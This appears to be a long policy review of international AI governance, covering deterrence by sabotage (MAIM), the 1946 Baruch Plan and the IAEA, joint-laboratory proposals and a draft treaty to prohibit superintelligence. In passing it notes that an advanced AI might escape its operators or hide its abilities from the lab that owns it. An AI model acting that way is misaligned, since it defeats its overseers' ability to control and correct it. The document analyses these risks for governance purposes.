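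The remaining part, *competitiveness*, is how states compete while none is allowed to win outright. The United States would adopt AI in its armed forces, for example in drones, and make more advanced chips at home in case it lost access to Taiwan's. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that rivalry continue in everything short of superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney, who reject much of the deterrence argument, support both nonproliferation and competitiveness.

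### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM's name deliberately echoes *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating counterattack. Wildeford and Delaney, building partly on work by three RAND analysts, list the features that made MAD reliable and find most of them missing or doubtful in MAIM.

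| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A nuclear attack, which is a single, distinct event | Progress towards superintelligence, which is gradual and has no agreed threshold |
| How visible a violation is | States can usually see missiles coming in time to react | Large data centres are visible, but a rival may misjudge what the AI inside can do |
| Whether an attack settles the matter | A retaliatory strike very probably causes unacceptable damage | The victim may rebuild, or move its training elsewhere |
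| What retaliation follows | A devastating counterattack on a known attacker | Unclear: the victim may not know who attacked, or may respond with much greater force |
| Whether the weapon can act alone | Warheads stay inert until someone launches them | An advanced AI might escape its operators |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics took the comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD) too literally, when it was meant as a teaching analogy. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. It also matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur, because a developer that expects sabotage from somebody already has a reason to stop.

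This resolves the objections about surviving a first strike and, in part, about attribution. But it makes visibility more important, because a state that acts in advance has to recognise the danger before anything has happened to it. Attribution also still matters, because a victim that cannot identify its attacker may blame the wrong country. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it in July 2026, and a similar break-in at a military AI project could look like the start of an attack by a rival state.

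Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. That comparison is closer but not very reassuring. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) recounts that the United States and Israel jointly struck Iran in February 2026 and a war followed. China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons with which to respond.

### Seeing progress and drawing a line

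A threat to punish AI progress is useless if the government making it cannot measure that progress, which it would have to do through spies. MIRI's essay gives several reasons why this would be hard. Developers themselves cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding software flaws. A model trained to write better programs also becomes better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. And developers can make a finished model considerably more capable through further training or better tools.

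*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will win access for inspectors. Abecassis finds this circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect, so it needs the inspections before it can make the threat that is supposed to produce them. The only way out he sees is to threaten things that are easy to find, such as harmless AI projects or property unrelated to AI. That amounts to blackmail, and states would have good reason to resist it.

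Hendrycks and Khoja reply, correctly, that governments will spy on each other's AI projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that states can deliberately make their projects easier to observe. But if states have to agree to do this, deterrence starts to depend on cooperation, which it was supposed to work without.

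Even with perfect information, states would still have to decide how much progress is too much. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursive self-improvement as a *red line*, the point at which a state would act. In their example, a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state is designing the next generation without human help. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, a tactic strategists call "salami slicing".

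Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the worry about timing by arguing that most forecasts put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time for sabotage. On vagueness, they argue that deterrence often works without a precise red line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. They accept that "AGI" would be too vague as a red line, but expect governments to refine their red lines by talking and, if necessary, by small acts of sabotage that show where the limit is.

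The example of cyberattacks shows that a vague threat can work. But automated research has no event as noticeable as a power grid going down. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has started, nobody could name the day it began. Hendrycks and Khoja's red line requires *full* autonomy, and companies can do a great deal of automated research before a foreign intelligence service could be sure that humans had stopped contributing.

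### Whether sabotage can stop a project

Step 4 depends largely on whether sabotage would defeat a project or only delay it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy if someone tampers with it. Destroying the hardware is also difficult. MIRI's essay cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have. AI chips are spread across different buildings and operators, and the operators can turn off the power when they notice an attack.

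Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises in which people play the American and Chinese governments during the development of superintelligence. The players often sabotage each other, and both programmes continue at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is limited, and players' choices are weak evidence of how much damage real attacks would do, but the games do suggest that sabotage need not lead to mutual restraint.

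In the terms of deterrence theory, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely mainly on *denial*, which means convincing a rival that its attempt will fail. The alternative is *punishment*, which means making the rival worse off even if the attempt succeeds. A simple calculation shows how demanding denial is. Suppose a state values winning at $V$, the project costs $c$, and saboteurs will stop it with probability $s$. If they do, the state also suffers a punishment $k$. Giving up is worth nothing, so the state is better off not trying only if

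$$s > \frac{V - c}{V + k}$$

Suppose winning is worth 20 times the cost of the project. Without punishment, saboteurs would have to stop the project at least 95% of the time to deter it. A punishment as bad as winning is good would lower that threshold to 47.5%. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably have to resort to punishment, which is more dangerous because it threatens people and property outside the AI project.

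Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make this point without algebra in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they observe that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or keeps going until a rival destroys it, so it might as well keep going.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even when a rival refuses to stop. The rival has to spend heavily on protecting itself, which leaves less for research. In the calculation, if protection made the project four times as expensive, saboteurs would need to succeed only 80% of the time. The threat could also discourage the rival from using the riskiest methods, if saboteurs made clear that those methods would provoke the strongest attacks. A rival that fortifies its data centres and refuses to negotiate also reveals its intentions.

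These benefits are real, but they support a weaker claim than step 4, because slowing a determined rival and learning its intentions falls short of deterring it. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that, in practice, no state would continue regardless of the response they describe.

A developer could also try to protect its project from sabotage by hiding it, burying it or dividing the training among many sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that a buried data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders. Rivals could also sabotage it during its long construction, or threaten something else the state values well before it opened. This is a good answer for now, because the most advanced training needs so many chips in one place.

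Deterrence by sabotage will probably become less reliable with time. A reader commenting on Delaney's review calculated that if algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, a training run that cost a billion dollars would cost about $4 million five years later. A government could hide a project of that size. The same reader suggested that once AI systems do most of the programming, rivals will lose their best human sources inside the laboratories. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour deterrence over racing, but warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, rivals would be left with only the threat of missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

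Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

### Escalation

A limited attack on a data centre could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who take that seriously might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If Washington thinks they would, China's threat of sabotage no longer deters it.

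Physical strikes would be worse. In his review for IAPS, Delaney notes that China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile strike on the United States that Americans would know was non-nuclear. American commanders would have to decide how to respond before they knew whether the incoming missiles carried nuclear warheads.

Rehman and colleagues worried that a state might misjudge a rival's progress and attack too early, and called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja counter that the state pursuing total dominance is the aggressor, and that a rival that sabotages it is defending itself. They add that building superintelligence creates the danger of miscalculation with or without MAIM. They think a country such as Russia might go straight to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best AI, and that agreed steps short of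 war make this less likely.

The case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is persuasive if states already understand superintelligence as its proponents do. But many officials do not yet see it that way, so a doctrine that justifies sabotage could create a new danger. Governments treat AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Wildeford and Delaney count this as an obstacle to MAIM, because a threat that breaks such a strong norm is hard to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the norm to change, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

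Dawn describes data centres as targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Kutuzov, writing for the investment news site Oninvest, contrasts attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Middle East with the optimism of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that physical strikes were unlikely. The three were discussing strikes meant to stop a superintelligence project, so the attacks do not refute them. But states that have seen commercial data centres attacked in one war may find it easier to imagine attacking them in another.

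Some of the discussion has also become more one-sided. According to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the Center for a New American Security published a report suggesting strikes to prevent China from reaching AGI first. The OECD text is an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor and may overstate what the report recommends. As described, the idea is very different from MAIM, in which a state that threatens its rival's project also accepts limits on its own. A state that bombed a competitor and continued its own project would be making the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

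### Prediction or policy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence, and recommend that states preserve their ability to do so and organise it better. *Superintelligence Strategy* denies advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. It presents itself as describing a form of deterrence that may arise anyway and suggesting how to make it safer. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper did not clearly separate the prediction from the recommendation, and a reader who defended the paper beneath their article agreed that it could have been clearer.

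Delaney later put numbers on the prediction for IAPS, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will launch attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives

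$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$$

These are one analyst's judgements, and readers of the review disagreed with them. One raised the first figure from 70% to 90%, arguing that China would want to keep up with the United States even if it did not fear total defeat. Another thought 70% much too high, because ageing party officials would find the idea outlandish and Chinese technology companies would keep assuring them that the gap was small. Delaney's second figure, 25%, also requires that attacks succeed, so it is a poor guide to whether a convincing threat would work without being carried out.

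Either the recommendation or the prediction could be right without the other. Delaney compares a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown after which China and the United States share the future, and an American race that China does not interrupt. Which policy someone prefers depends on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how likely they think researchers are to solve alignment without extra time, and how much they mind sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a considerable risk of war to get one.

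The United States could also reject MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it fortifies its data centres, conceals its progress and threatens massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. It would preserve the possibility of an American victory, which MAIM gives up and some American leaders may want to keep. A president who slowed AI development under a Chinese threat would also face accusations of giving in to blackmail.

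### From threats to agreements

Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as a route to cooperation. They argue that wary rivals will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it, and that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) gives them practice at both. States that dislike inspections may come to prefer them to constant sabotage. Once inspections exist, the parties can agree on earlier and more precise limits and enforce them with the threat of sabotage. Delaney agrees in his IAPS review that whether a standoff lasts depends on verification, because without it each side has to worry that the other will secretly break out.

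The threat of sabotage would help with the commitment problem, since a state that can still disable its rival's project does not have to rely on promises. But the threat lasts only as long as the projects stay vulnerable, and negotiations could take longer than that.

In MIRI's essay, Abecassis suggests keeping the threat but moving the red line earlier, so that states would act against the manufacture of advanced chips, or the concentration of compute in data centres, long before anyone can automate AI research. Outsiders can see a chip factory much more easily than a model's abilities, and a state that detects a violation would have more time to respond. However, the world would also wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Abecassis contrasts MAIM with a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue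 data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky proposed using force to uphold an agreement, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of force to bring one about.

Analysts at RAND have proposed alternatives to deterrence by sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, so that the United States can get through the arrival of AGI without having to win the race or stop it. This strategy also draws on the Cold War, specifically on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. It implies that American data centres should be built to be hard to disable, but under MAIM a rival could take that as a sign that the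 United States was preparing to race.

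## International ownership and inspection, from atomic energy to AI

Whether governments threaten rivals' AI projects or fortify their own, each still has a national project. An older idea is to take the most dangerous work away from governments and give it to an international body they own jointly. The United States proposed this for atomic energy in 1946. The proposal failed, and the world settled for inspections of national nuclear programmes. Proposals for AI have copied both the ownership and the inspection models.

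### The authority that would have owned the atom

In January 1946 the US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second most senior official, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. The committee gave the job to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. Historians call the group's report the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

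Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first tried to design a system of inspection, but concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that inspection alone would fail. Making fuel for a power station involves much of the same work as making material for a bomb. A treaty that allowed one and banned the other would therefore depend on each country's word, and the suspicion that others were cheating would give every country a reason to cheat first.

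Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they inspected, because they could not search intelligently for a factory if they didn't know the principle it worked on. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual staff as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a dreary job.

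The proposed Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, run every plant that could produce bomb material, and research atomic explosives to stay ahead of anyone trying to evade it. Countries could still run research reactors and power stations with the Authority's fuel and under its licence.

Inspection would be much easier if only the Authority could run certain kinds of plant. An inspector who found a government running one would have proof of a violation without having to establish what the plant was for.

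The scheme relied on the fact that nobody could make atomic energy without uranium. The consultants wrote that the problem would be vastly harder if clay or iron would also work. The scheme also relied on their mistaken belief that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that no country could use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not technically possible.

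### Who would go first

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" and changed the plan considerably. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for a long debate. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

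Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to begin with disarmament. Under his plan, countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six to punish violations, according to the contemporary press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The veto would remain. He later clarified that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, the N.Z. Press Association reported that July in *Atomic Energy Control*.

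Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would give up its knowledge and factories in stages and its bombs last. Neither the consultants nor Baruch set a date for the United States to stop making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn what it wanted to know in the first stage and then withdraw. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium resources, and that the United States was asking them to give up both before it decided whether to continue.

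The Soviet sequence was just as one-sided, since the United States would have destroyed all its bombs and then had to trust the Soviet Union not to build any. In either sequence, the side that moved first would lose its means of making the other follow. Even negotiating could help another country build a bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for a proper debate could shorten a five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

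The veto mattered much less than Baruch claimed. Wallace and Acheson both saw that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told the public that abolishing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to trade it for something more useful.

Neither side changed its position in the following six months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Kihss (1946) reported for the *New York Herald Tribune* that the Commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union did have a veto there, so the abstention effectively defeated it.

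### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would not have saved it. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, was not especially afraid of an arms race, and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, so they saw little reason to give it up. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

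Even with goodwill, inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. Fear of such an attack was realistic. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that year, which surprised most American planners.

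In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, officially offered to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that extreme proposals can become policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. People at the time had just lived through a world war and seen the destruction of Hiroshima. Governments may have to act on AI before they see such a clear demonstration of its dangers.

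Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences between atomic energy and AI, most of which make AI harder to control. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, whereas private companies build AI and businesses everywhere already use it. Extra warheads add little once a country can survive a first strike and retaliate, but better AI has no obvious point at which it stops being useful. But they thought in 2021 that the great powers were less ideologically opposed than in 1946 and knew more about each other. They also warn against generalizing too much from a single case.

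### The inspectorate that came later

The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. Five years later governments created a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) recounts. The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Countries own their material, and the Agency does not run their reactors.

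Its basic method is bookkeeping. The operator of a nuclear plant declares how much material it has, and inspectors check the records by weighing and sampling. They also use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. At the end of each period they calculate

$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

The plutonium measured at a plant rarely matches its books exactly, because no measurement is perfect. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and can measure it to within 1%, its books could be off by 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, without anyone cheating. Inspectors therefore need seals and cameras as well. The consultants of 1946 foresaw this sort of difficulty.

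The Agency's worst failures involved programmes it was not inspecting. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access to undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept it. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can report it to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and inspections are probably part of the reason.

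This kind of accounting would not work for model weights because a thief can copy them without leaving anything missing from the inventory, whereas stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall. Inspectors could count AI chips, however, and most plans for checking compliance start with chips.

### OpenAI's call for an AI inspectorate

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an IAEA for superintelligence in a May 2023 post. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their deployment. Companies would still own their models and keep the profits, and anyone who met the standards could build. The post did not specify who would vote in the new body.

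OpenAI has not consistently argued for this idea. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he again said the world might need something like the IAEA.

The arguments of 1946 apply strongly to an AI inspectorate. Its staff would need to understand systems that the developers themselves only partly understand, and the developers would still be racing each other. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the investigators of the July 2026 attack could not read all the evidence.

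### One laboratory for the world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a return to international ownership. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training a model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP and would make cloud-computing companies enforce the limit. They would also deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that refused to join or broke the rules. Work on specialised systems for tasks such as medical imaging could continue outside MAGIC.

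This plan lets work on superintelligence continue in one place, unlike a treaty that bans it altogether. MAGIC would first try to build systems that matched the best models of 2023 and were provably safe, and only then slowly make them more capable. If it could not prove they were safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

Any country could join MAGIC and would receive a fair share of the benefits, at first scientific discoveries and later also economic gains. But only carefully vetted researchers would see the most sensitive work. MAGIC would in effect own the models. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule and deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first impose national bans and then turn them into a treaty. *Taking control* (2023) makes a similar proposal and claims that MAGIC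 would bring AI under democratic oversight, but this claim is hard to assess without knowing who would vote.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a commonly cited precedent for this sort of project. Its members share machines that few of them could afford alone. But CERN publishes its results and does no military work, whereas a superintelligence laboratory would have to keep secrets, and its results would have obvious military uses. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to vet even its safety research before sharing it, since a method that gets more out of a small model might make a large one dangerous.

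### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar prefer a commercial model. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they argue that people will use AGI mainly for business, so neither CERN nor the Manhattan Project is the best comparison. Their precedent is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to build and own a global system of communications satellites. Members' votes depended on how much they invested.

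MacAskill drafted a treaty for an international AGI project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. China could join later as an ordinary member. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope of making China more willing to take part.

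The organisation would own the models and pay one or more companies to develop them. Its equity would be divided as follows.

| Holder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, half in equal shares and half by population | 10% |
| Other members, including companies and individuals | 23% |

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, while companies and individuals would have no vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

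Members would need the organisation's approval to train a model with more than $10^{27}$ FLOP outside the project, and the training would be supervised to ensure that the model could do little to automate AI research. Non-members that respected the limit would be "in good standing" and would receive part of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with all other non-members.

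| | IAEA-like agency | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the models | The companies that build them | The consortium | The organisation |
| Who votes | Not specified | Not specified | Countries, in proportion to equity |
| Who may build outside | Anyone who passes inspection | Nobody above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Members, with approval above $10^{27}$ FLOP |
| Who gains | The companies | All members, "equitably" | Investors, plus countries in good standing |

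MacAskill thinks that the United States might accept this because it would share the cost, secure its supply of chips and keep most of the control. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or sell it to China. He concedes that such threats are unlikely today but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. He calls the note a work in progress and says its details are almost certainly wrong.

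### Who controls the joint project

A single project with a monopoly on AGI would be extremely powerful, and whoever captured it could become a dictator. MacAskill takes this risk seriously and argues that a coalition is safer than an American government project because each member will fear the others and insist on checks. He accepts that well-regulated private companies would be less centralised than either.

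His voting rules may provide weaker checks than he intends. The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else combined has only 48% of the equity. To pass one it would need another 14.7 points, slightly less than the other founders hold between them. But equity that companies and individuals buy carries no vote. If the two-thirds rule applies only to equity that does, and $x$ per cent of the total does not, the American share of the votes is

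$$\frac{52}{100 - x}$$

This reaches two thirds when $x$ is 22, and outside investors could buy up to 23%. The United States would then have enough votes on its own to pass a major decision, including a change to the treaty. The only remaining check would be a rule that six of the nine founders must agree, which appears in MacAskill's summary but not in the voting clause of his draft treaty. Drafters could easily fix this, for example by capping any one country's votes.

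MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and unlocking them would require the agreement of two thirds. The encryption would mainly protect a model in storage. Once the founders had unlocked the weights to run a model in an American data centre, the protection would depend on that building's security. The kill switches would be more useful then, but if one leader could use them alone, any founder could shut down the project for reasons unrelated to safety.

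Countries outside the inner circle have a different worry, which is that the United States would control the organisation. In 1946 the physicist D.V. Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, said that an international atomic authority would "in reality, probably" be American. China could reasonably make the same objection to an organisation in which the United States has 52% of the equity. MacAskill acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or war. He hopes that money and promises will persuade it to cooperate, but this has the same commitment problem as an American offer to share the benefits later.

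A body that treated China and the United States as equals would avoid this problem, and Hausenloy and colleagues would like both countries to champion MAGIC. MacAskill rejects a global project under the UN because it would be less feasible, would concede more to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council. The United States seems more likely to accept his version, but it does less to address the rivalry that makes international control necessary.

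### Secrecy and speed

The more countries have access to a project, the easier it is for a spy to get in. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be one of the most secure places on Earth, disconnected from the internet. Its researchers would know only their own part of the work and face prison for leaks. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets.

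Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist on the Manhattan Project, passed information about it to the Soviet Union. A spy in an AI laboratory might do even more damage, because a copied model's weights would be ready to use, while the Soviets still had to build a bomb from what Fuchs gave them.

But competing companies also have secrets to steal, and many have poor security. One well-funded project would be easier to protect than several laboratories racing each other. MacAskill proposes offering outsiders benefits, partly to make theft less tempting. The best arrangement is probably the one Hausenloy and colleagues suggest, in which many countries observe the ban but only a few have access to the research.

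International bodies can also be slow. MacAskill lists bureaucracy among the main dangers of his own proposal, because it could let a competitor overtake the project or lead to incompetent decisions that allow AI to take over. He therefore keeps the founding group small and lets the United States settle routine matters, which speeds up decisions but reduces the other members' control. Slowness would matter less if the project kept its monopoly, because no competitor would be close behind, but it would still matter a great deal in an emergency, when a committee of nine governments might take longer to act than a single company.

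### If the joint laboratory loses control

Joint ownership does not solve alignment. An international laboratory would have to run the same kinds of tests that led to the July attack. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that accidents with atomic energy are probably easier to manage than accidents with AI, because bombs and power plants are not intelligent systems that adapt. An AI system might also hide its abilities from the laboratory that owns it, which uranium cannot do.

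The main safety benefit of a monopoly is that it gives the developer time to take precautions. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers cut their precautions to beat a rival, so a developer without rivals has no reason to cut them. MAGIC is designed to provide this benefit. Hausenloy and colleagues admit, however, that little empirical evidence supports the safer kinds of AI they hope to build, and that a single laboratory may progress more slowly than many groups trying different ideas. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, although that would be harder to secure.

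MacAskill wants a project that could pause for months at a time when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. To get far enough ahead to pause, the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner and thinks the extra control is worth it. That control depends on the project stopping when it should. His draft requires a two-thirds vote to deploy a model but specifies no test result that would force the project to stop training one.

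### Uranium and software

The 1946 plan could concentrate on uranium because it had no substitute. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that compute can play the same role for AI because every training method needs it, chips are physical objects, and cloud companies already measure how much compute their customers use.

The amount of uranium in a bomb does not fall much from year to year, but the compute needed for a given AI ability does. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes $10^{27}$ FLOP today will take only about $4 \times 10^{24}$ in five years. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that governments can lower the limit as methods improve, and MacAskill would let his organisation adjust its threshold too. This works for a while, but each reduction brings more companies and universities under the ban and gives inspectors more places to check. Eventually the limit would cover hardware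 that many people own for ordinary reasons, and the authorities would be trying to control something as common as clay or iron, a problem the consultants of 1946 were relieved to avoid.

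## A treaty to prohibit superintelligence

Under the plans for joint ownership, one laboratory would keep developing more capable AI. Supporters of a *prohibition* want nobody to build AI above a stated level, either permanently or until certain conditions are met. In October 2025 tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Time, September 2026), Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

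Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, drafted fifteen articles for a possible ban, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They admit that governments do not yet have the will to adopt the articles and that many of the draft's numbers are guesses.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, so the draft's argument doesn't depend on catastrophe being that likely. It is less clear whether AI researchers believe the risk reaches even 10%. In a 2023 survey that the draft cites, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms humans at everything.

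### Starting with the United States and China

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer somewhere else would probably catch up within a couple of years. A ban therefore has to cover the whole world eventually, but it has to begin with the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers and enough influence to bring in other countries.

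The draft treaty gives China and the United States equal power. They would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would set policy and could act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the technical limits. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

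China would find this treaty more attractive than MacAskill's proposed organisation, in which the United States would hold 52% of the equity. Other countries might like it less. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore their recommendations. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join anyway, because only members could own or make AI chips in quantity, and because the United States and China could impose sanctions on those that refused. Taiwan's political status complicates any treaty on chips. Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the draft's commentary suggests a similar arrangement.

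The United States would give up its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list as a drawback. But neither country would have to go first, because both would declare their chips within the same 120 days. Under the American plan of 1946, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium before the United States gave up any bombs. An appendix outlines smaller steps that could come earlier, such as confidential yearly reports on high-risk systems and advance notice of large training runs.

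### The limits on training and chips

The main limits apply to the amount of compute that a developer uses to train a model.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| From $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

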